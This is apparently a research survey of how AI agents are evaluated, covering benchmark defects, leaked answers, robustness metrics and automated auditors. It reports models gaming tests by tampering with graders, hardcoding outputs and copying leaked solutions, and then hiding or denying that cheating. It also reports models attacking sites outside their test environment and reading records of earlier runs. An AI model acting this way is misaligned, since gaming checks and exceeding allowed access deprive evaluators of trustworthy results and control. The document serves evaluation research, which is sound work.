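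AI agents did much of the work of checking the benchmark's tasks for defects. One agent gathered each task's files, old transcripts and users' complaints. A second classified any defect and proposed a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The benchmark's maintainers then decided what to change. Their review was needed because only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged were among the 28 finally repaired, and the agents missed 29% of those 28. The agents also flagged 14 of 34 tasks from another collection. People confirmed 12 of the 14 but also found defects the agents had missed.

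In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve relied on software, websites or other outside resources that had changed since release. Eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory. Some had more than one defect.

Five tasks account for 63% of the total change in pass rates. The pass rate on one of them, which involves a program that works in both C and Python, rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Repairs also removed some false passes. The pass rate on a typesetting task fell from 53% to 37% because a broken set-up had left the old grader with nothing to compare the answers with.

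Evaluators can fix a disagreement between a task's instructions and its tests by changing either one. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier released repaired versions of 11 tasks, with the instructions changed to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because fuller instructions can give away part of the answer.

They then ran 19 agents on both versions. The largest gain was 12 points. According to the line they fitted, an agent that scored 60% on the old version would typically score about 64.5% on the new one. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones they would have failed anyway.

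Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex scaffold than in Terminus 2. Most of that gap disappeared when agents could take up to 32 times as long, so the standard scores partly measured speed.

### When is a stable ranking enough?

The order of the 19 agents hardly changed between the two versions, and no agent moved more than three places. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979.

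Defects that block all agents equally make them look weaker than they are but don't change their ranking. For example, if a grader rejects every answer on a fifth of the tasks, two agents that solve 90% and 80% of the other tasks will score 72% and 64% overall, and the gap between them will shrink from 10 points to 8.

A buyer choosing the best of several agents can tolerate errors in their absolute scores if the scores are well separated. An airline that will let an agent work unsupervised only if it succeeds 95% of the time needs an accurate absolute score. So does a developer deciding whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, or anyone forecasting when agents will reach a given level.

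Even with a correlation of 0.958, closely matched agents can change places. A wide spread of abilities helps keep the correlation high, as with Ndzomga's shortened benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose more than 7 points above the fitted line and climbed three places, which could easily decide which agent leads a leaderboard. Some defects help only the agents that exploit them, so the next repair may change the ranking.

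### What happened to SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter faulty problems out of SWE-bench. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the problems required particular implementation details, and those for another 18.8% checked for features missing from the description. One set of tests required a function with a specific name that wasn't in the description.

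The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If no agent could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%. The 59.4% cannot be applied to the rest of the benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with.

The solutions had also leaked into training data. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and every one could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the version of Django that had introduced that parameter. The two flaws make each other worse, because an overly narrow test favours a model that remembers the original fix.

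OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice on July 8, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers counted 249.

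The leading score on those tasks was 80.3%. If 30% are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too loose, and agents may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

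SWE-bench Verified can still be useful for comparing scaffolds that run the same model, as Liu and Han did, because a memorised solution should help each scaffold about equally. It is much less suitable for comparing models that may have memorised different solutions.

### Would the maintainers accept the work?

Tests can also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

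METR made that adjustment by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Acceptance was on average 24 points below the benchmark score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Because the 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published intervals don't include.

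The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code. Those are false passes by any standard. They rejected others for poor style or for not following the project's conventions. These are false passes if the score is used to claim that the work was ready to use, but not if the claim is only that the agent fixed the bug.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get feedback and revise, so METR does not conclude that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

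METR also had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and they found valid work in only one of 27 tasks. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the samples differ. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be common. METR looked at failures by a mix of models, and in many of those cases the code was presumably just wrong. METR's sample is also small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

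### Leaks, shortcuts and exploits

A sound grader can still pass an agent that didn't do the work. The agent may find or remember a *leaked* answer. It may take a *shortcut*, such as writing a program that returns the expected values without calculating them. Or it may *exploit* the scoring by tampering with the tests or the environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against combining different kinds of score exploitation into a single rate, because they work in different ways.

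Transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain several examples. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. On two scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The official code for τ-bench included an agent scaffold whose prompt contained worked examples, some of which were actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

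Scores can also hide differences between failures. An agent that gives no answer gets a zero, and so does one that publishes the user's credit card details while failing the task. The agents that booked flights with the wrong card made an error that would be far more serious for a customer than a typical benchmark score would show.

### How often do current models cheat?

AISI has measured this in its cybersecurity tests, where it counts out-of-scope actions as cheating. Every model it checked attempted to cheat. The rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

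| Model | Share of 475 runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. Even if all 475 runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

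How often models exploit the scoring depends heavily on the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, while the older DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in 13.9% of cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. A model that behaves well on standard tasks may also cheat on harder versions of them.

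*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found the same dependence within one study. No agent cheated in any run on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, but the main auditor flagged most runs on BFCL, a test of tool use. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly cheated by writing training data based on the test questions, whereas GPT models sometimes did so by repeating the same procedure with different random seeds and keeping the best result. These patterns are based on only 36 instances, so they are suggestive at best.

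The highest figure for leaked answers comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful runs. Opus might have solved some of those tasks without the answer, but the score can't show how many.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and several other targets outside their test environment, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Removing the answers from the agent's own machine therefore may not be enough to prevent cheating.

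### When a failed run deserved to pass

Graders also reject good work, as when Claude Opus 4.5 used the loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic reports that the same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, and then 95% after a researcher fixed the grading, clarified ambiguous tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold. Because the scaffold changed too, the grader's faults explain only part of the gain, and how large a part is unknown.

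Some METR tasks once told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. An agent that followed the instructions exactly could fail, and one that ignored the target could pass.

Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in many attempts without ever succeeding, the task is usually broken. Repeated failure is therefore a good reason to check the task, but not enough reason to delete it. AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, was solvable despite GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Evaluators can use a reference solution to show that a task is solvable, without waiting for a better model.

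Some unexpected solutions should fail, though. If Ana's agent wrote a confirmed seat directly into the database without using the booking tool, the grader might pass it, but Ana could arrive at the airport without a seat. The developer can decide many such cases in advance by stating which methods are allowed.

### What do transcripts add?

A score doesn't show how the agent got its result, but a transcript can. Anthropic's staff don't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. In some internal tests, they found Claude had gained an advantage by reading records of earlier runs, which the test environment should have deleted.

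A reviewer who reads only the failures would miss problems like this. If 2% of an agent's passes come from shortcuts, a reviewer who reads 30 random passes has a 45% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to read about 150 for a 95% chance. The reviewer should find shortcuts sooner by starting with surprising passes, such as a hard task that a weak agent solved in a few steps.

Kapoor and colleagues had too many transcripts for people to read, so they searched them with Docent, a tool that uses language models. They then checked a sample of the runs it flagged. This check shows how many of the flags were right but not how many shortcuts Docent missed, so the eight cases of leaked answers they found are best read as a minimum.

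Some cheating may leave no clear trace in the transcript. For example, a model can reproduce a memorised fix without mentioning that it has seen it before. AISI also found that models often didn't discuss cheating in their visible reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Comparing a model's results on published tasks with its results on new, unpublished ones can provide evidence of leaked answers that a transcript doesn't.

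### How should a shortcut count?

An evaluator who finds shortcuts can score them in several ways. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent does the task 50 times, fails 30 times and passes by a shortcut 20 times. Counting the shortcuts as failures gives a score of 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. Leaving those runs out gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

Without cheating, the agent would have succeeded in somewhere between 50% and 70% of runs. The rate can't be narrowed further because nobody knows how the 20 runs in which it cheated would otherwise have ended. Leaving those runs out assumes that it would have succeeded in them as often as in the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck.

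The choice can overwhelm everything else in the measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
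| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is partly why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

Counting a shortcut as a failure makes sense for a customer, since the work wasn't done. It may even be too generous, because after an honest failure the customer at least knows that the job remains. But when a government institute wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous, scoring a shortcut as zero can mislead, because the model may have been able to do the task properly but found an easier way. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. Until then, the evaluator can publish the lowest and highest possible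 scores alongside the rate of cheating.

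## How is robustness measured, and what do the measurements miss?

An agent that does a task properly in a test may still fail when small details change. The airline's agent might move Ana's flight correctly when she asks for "Friday morning" but search the wrong day for a customer who types "fri am". It might also fail when the reservation system is slow, or after an update that renames the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber". *Robustness* is how well an agent's performance holds up under changes like these, which should not affect whether it can do the job.

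The usual method is *perturbation testing*. The evaluator runs a set of tasks normally, changes something, runs the same tasks again and divides the second success rate by the first. The change may be a new wording of the request, a different order or format for the data, or new names for the tools. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes tests that replaced tool names with synonyms ("find" for "search") and then with meaningless labels such as "z1", without changing how the tools worked. In *fault injection*, the evaluator makes some tool calls time out or return errors.

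*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) grades reworded tasks by their outcomes. For example, two differently worded requests for the same meeting should result in the same calendar entry, whatever steps the agent takes.

### How precise is a robustness ratio?

Suppose an agent attempts 26 airline tasks five times each. It succeeds in 80% of runs with the original wording and 70% with new wording, so its ratio is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875.

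Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the margin of error has to come from differences between tasks. For each task, the evaluator takes the success rate with the new wording and subtracts 0.875 times the normal success rate. If the standard deviation of these 26 differences is 0.25, the standard error of the ratio is

(0.25 / √26) / 0.80 ≈ 0.061.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.00, so the new wording may have reduced the agent's successes by a quarter or hardly at all.

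### What are the twelve reliability metrics?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability. The paper draws these dimensions from safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
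|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and similar measures vary more between runs |
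| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults divided by the normal rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
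| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it did |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

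The tasks were GAIA's 165 questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o also wrote five rewordings of each task, using typos and abbreviations to imitate a hurried user. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a judge checked for rule violations and estimated how serious they were.

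### Which parts of reliability improved?

The February preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It does not cover the leading models of late 2026.

Calibration and safety improved noticeably. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

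Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some recent models. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance as a guide to which runs to trust, so the airline could not use it to decide which bookings a person should check.

Most models scored close to 1 for faults and environment changes, but their scores for rewording varied more. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public site for the results, scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. The four newest models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

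The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file stored with each task and from public websites, and blocked both sources for the final version. Leaks like these can inflate robustness scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that has found the answer can give it however the question is worded.

### Is consistency independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. For outcome consistency, that isn't true of either version of the formula.

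The preprint divided the variance of a task's results by *p*(1 − *p*) and subtracted the answer from 1. It used the sample variance, which for *K* pass-or-fail runs is always *p*(1 − *p*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). Everything except *K* cancels, so any task with mixed results scores

1 − *K*/(*K* − 1) = −1/(*K* − 1).

With five runs, a task with mixed results scores −0.25, which the code raised to 0. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as two out of five, so the metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share depends on accuracy. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would get five matching results on 59% of them, compared with 6% for an agent with a 50% chance.

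Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version uses (2*p* − 1)². This gives 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 for four successes out of five, and 0.04 for three out of five. But the minimum score still depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 90% of all runs must score at least (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, however its failures are distributed across tasks. The minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and zero at 50%.

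Princeton University's tracker shows this pattern. The four most accurate agents, with accuracy of 75% to 80%, have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, ranks fifth for consistency with 0.80 because it consistently fails. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency score, 0.55.

The metric does add information at middling accuracy. The even and uneven agents from the earlier example both succeed in 60% of runs, but score 0.04 and 0.68. One measure without the accuracy floor is *B*/(*B* + *W*), the share of total variance that lies between tasks. It is 0 for the even agent, 0.67 for the uneven one, and 1 for an agent that repeats itself perfectly, at any accuracy between 0 and 100%.

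### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The study's main conclusion is that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their accuracy. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that this gap may be one reason agents have not affected jobs as quickly as some people predicted.

The two trends are on different scales, though, so their slopes are hard to compare. Every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves much less room to rise than there is for accuracy. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, so perfect robustness would add at most about 0.05 to any agent's overall score.

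Overall reliability also correlates strongly with accuracy, at about 0.92 across the tracker's 15 agents, although the study found a weaker relationship on GAIA than on τ-bench. Part of the correlation comes from the Brier score. An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0.83 if it succeeded in 80% of runs but only 0.43 if it succeeded in 30%, even though its confidence would be no help in either case in telling which runs had failed.

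The blog post gives three reasons why its conclusion could be wrong. First, the choice of metrics is partly subjective, although the team fixed the list before running the experiments. Second, reliability might stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, but the team argues that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Third, slower progress may still be fast, since a straight-line projection would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. The team doubts that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

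I think the evidence for a gap is stronger for particular abilities than for the overall score. For example, discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, has barely improved on GAIA, and more accurate agents still need it.

### How much depends on the changes the tester picks?

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but stumble over rewording. Pseudocode in the paper's appendix suggests a simple explanation. The testing software triggers a fault on 20% of calls, but then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. If the study's code works the same way, the agent sees a fault on only

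0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. In a run with ten calls, there is an 81% chance that it sees none. A ratio near 1 on this test is weak evidence that an agent can recover from failures.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher set of changes and found very different results. It removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in the user's message, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions, for twelve kinds of change in total. When something essential was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking for it. Ten models lost an average of 22% of their normal score on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks, and 26% on Toolathlon, which involves many software tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lost between 6% and 16%.

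Robustness on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of robustness on the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% on APEX-Agents but 28% on Toolathlon. Leaving information out of the user's message was by far the most harmful change on Toolathlon, whereas several kinds of change were about equally harmful on APEX-Agents.

Less conspicuous changes sometimes did more damage. Making a tool's description misleading lowered the success rate of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. These figures come from only 19 to 23 changes of each kind, but a plausible explanation is that a missing tool is obvious, while a false description produces no error message. The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed after a change, and in 27 of them they found no sign of doubt about any value or answer.

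### When "equivalent" wordings are not equivalent

A reworded task tests robustness only if it means the same thing as the original. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword tasks, and the only filters they describe remove stray formatting and texts under ten characters, without checking whether the meaning changed.

Their own examples show why someone should check that a rewording keeps the original meaning. An original GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording says that the tower is in France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. In an airline example, a customer with "3 checked bags" becomes one with "a few bags with me---three total". An agent could reasonably take these for hand luggage, and it would then fail the task. Only the Eiffel Tower example uses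 the style of rewording behind the main results.

Rewordings that add hints make an agent look more robust than it is, and those that lose details make it look less robust. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, so a person should check the rewordings for both. Checking five rewordings of each of 26 tasks takes one person about a day.

### What can a single ratio hide?

The ratio is capped at 1, so it doesn't show improvements. If an agent succeeds more often with a new wording, its ratio is still 1, even though the improvement may mean the original instructions were unclear. Eight of the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker score 1.00 for faults, so the published figures can't show whether any of them did better with faults than without.

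The limit also biases the average downwards, because it lowers chance results above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. With a standard error of 0.061, a perfectly robust agent would average about 0.98. Publishing the ratio without the limit would solve both problems.

An unreliable baseline can distort the ratio much more. Xu and colleagues ran each of their 25 tasks per benchmark once without changes. Hunyuan-3-High scored 16% on Toolathlon, or four successes, and 8.3% with the changes, a loss of 48%. If one of those four runs had failed, the loss would have been 31%.

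A ratio of 1 can also hide a lot of change. If a new wording breaks four tasks and fixes four others, the success rate stays the same, but four kinds of customer now get worse service. Xu and colleagues found that the tasks affected by different kinds of change only partly overlapped. Detecting such changes requires results for each task, with enough repeats.

The success rate also doesn't show how much work the agent had to do. In Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs, the changes raised average token use by 73%. The median hardly changed, so a few runs with very high token use caused most of the increase. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) compared the routes agents took, and report that this is far more sensitive to problems than the success rate of single attempts.

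None of these tests measures resistance to deliberate attack, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Suppose one wording in a thousand persuades the airline's agent to grant a forbidden refund. Five random rewordings have a 0.5% chance of including such a wording, but a fraudster who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding one. Testing against attackers therefore requires someone to search for the worst case.

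### Why not test every combination?

Real customers can send badly worded requests while the server is slow, so an evaluator may want to test several changes together. Gupta combined three levels of rewording with two levels of fault injection, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten changes, each on or off, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. With 66 tasks and five repeats, testing them all would take 337,920 runs and cost roughly $620,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 a run.

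*Pairwise testing* needs only six settings, or 1,980 runs, which would cost about $3,600. With the ten changes labelled A to J, the settings could be:

| Setting | Changes that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each change is on in three of the last five settings, and no two changes have the same three. Any two sets of three settings chosen from five overlap, so every pair of changes is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each change in a pair is also on at least once without the other. Both are off in setting 1.

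Testing only these six settings relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures involve only a few interacting changes. The six settings would miss any failure that needs A, F and I together, which is one of 30 groups of three, out of a possible 120, that they never test.

There is good evidence from conventional software that most failures depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reported that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of 109 flaws in medical devices. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, draws the same general lesson, but for strong assurance it recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, which takes many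 more settings than covering pairs.

Pairwise testing also assumes that a harmful combination will be noticeable when it occurs. Ordinary software usually gives the same result each time, but an agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time will fail at least two of five runs about 26% of the time by chance. And because six changes are on at once in settings 2 to 6, the evaluator needs further runs to find out which of them caused a real drop in success.

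Evidence from smaller AI models suggests that combined changes can cause failures that the same changes don't cause separately. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. It applied five kinds of image damage and five kinds of text change at four strengths each, separately and in all 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so the average success rate looked almost perfect. About 90% of the failures recurred on a rerun, so most were not random.

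With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise designs found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the most severe combinations first found 65% to 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. These models took no actions, so the percentages may not carry over to agents. But an evaluator with results from earlier agents could try starting with the combinations that made those agents fail.

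## What does testing for one failure at a time prove?

Many teams also start from known failures when they first test an agent. Suppose the airline finds that its agent cancelled a customer's whole booking to move one flight. An engineer recreates the situation, writes a check that the return flight still exists, and runs the test on every new version. Writing tests for particular failures that someone has seen or imagined is called *ad-hoc failure testing*. Unlike systematic changes to wording or tools, these tests don't come from a defined set of situations, which limits what a pass can prove.

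### Where do the tests come from?

Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which they can find in bug trackers and support queues. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Once the agent passes a test reliably, the test moves to a *regression suite*, which checks that new versions can still do what old ones could. The pass rate on this suite should be near 100%.

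Anthropic also recommends testing the opposite case. If the airline checks only that its agent refuses forbidden refunds, a version that refuses every refund will get a perfect score.

Other tests come from experts who imagine what could go wrong. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses written scenario instructions called "seeds". According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers collect ideas for seeds from real incidents, safety research and colleagues, including situations that would matter only for more capable models. They try rough drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the transcripts and revise. Version 2.0 added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. In some of the new ones, several agents have a chance to collude, or an agent receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

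In the least formal method, developers try things and see what breaks. El Filali and Bedar consider it weak but useful for catching obvious failures early.

### How does an automated auditor work?

An *automated auditor* is a language model that runs test scenarios on another model, and often invents them too. *Bloom*, a companion to Petri, measures one chosen behaviour. Suppose the airline wants to know how readily its agent claims to have made a booking that failed. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain, the tool works in four stages:

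1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how it might arise.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents detailed scenarios. In one, the booking system might time out while a customer is hurrying to the airport.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the customer and makes up the tools' responses while the agent does its job. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
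4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the results.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Because the auditor keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns, this rate can be far higher than the rate ordinary customers would see.

Nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on behaviours they had planted. They used hidden instructions to give models ten odd traits, then ran 50 scenarios for each trait on both the altered model and the original. Bloom told the two apart for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model turned out to show about as often as the altered one.

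The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. These two judges had an advantage because the team had refined the prompts by studying the mistakes these judges made.

This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, consistent tendency, but much weaker evidence that it can detect failures that appear once in thousands of runs. The results also depend on the choice of auditor. For one planted trait, the measured gap between the altered and original models was about one point with GPT-5 as the auditor and about six points with the other auditors.

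Petri explores more widely and is better suited to finding behaviours that nobody has described yet. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 came out in May 2026. Anthropic says this version includes Bloom and Dish, an add-on that tests a model with the system prompt and scaffold it would have in real use. Anthropic also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, so that no AI developer controls it.

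Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried rewarding auditors for alarming findings and, separately, for identifying planted behaviours. Both rewards taught auditors to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, as long as some of the targets had nothing planted in them. A person should therefore confirm an auditor's finding before anyone treats it as a real failure.

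### What can 300 clean runs prove?

One confirmed failure proves that the agent can fail in that way. If the agent charges the wrong card once, the airline has a bug to fix, even if it doesn't know how often the bug occurs.

A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

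(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the *rule of three*, no failures in 300 runs puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, because a higher true rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. A 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the airline would need about three million clean runs, which would cost roughly $5.5 million at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run.

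The bound gets weaker if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the agent either always or never fails in a given scenario. The evaluator then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also gets weaker if the grader misses failures. If it detects only half of them, 300 runs with no detected failures give a bound of 2%.

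### Why don't hand-picked scenarios give a bound?

The rule of three applies only to the population the runs were drawn from. If the airline picks 300 of last month's requests at random, the 1% bound applies to requests like last month's. If an engineer writes 300 scenarios, the bound applies to the kinds of scenarios that engineer tends to write.

Suppose the written scenarios perfectly represent 40% of real requests, and the agent passes them all. Its failure rate on the other 60% could be anything, so the bound on the overall rate is

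0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 100% = 60.4%.

In practice the airline wouldn't know the 40% either.

Experts can make a test hard only in ways they have thought of, so real requests may be hard in ways the tests don't cover. An agent that passes the experts' difficult scenarios therefore won't necessarily do even better on ordinary requests, though people often argue that it should.

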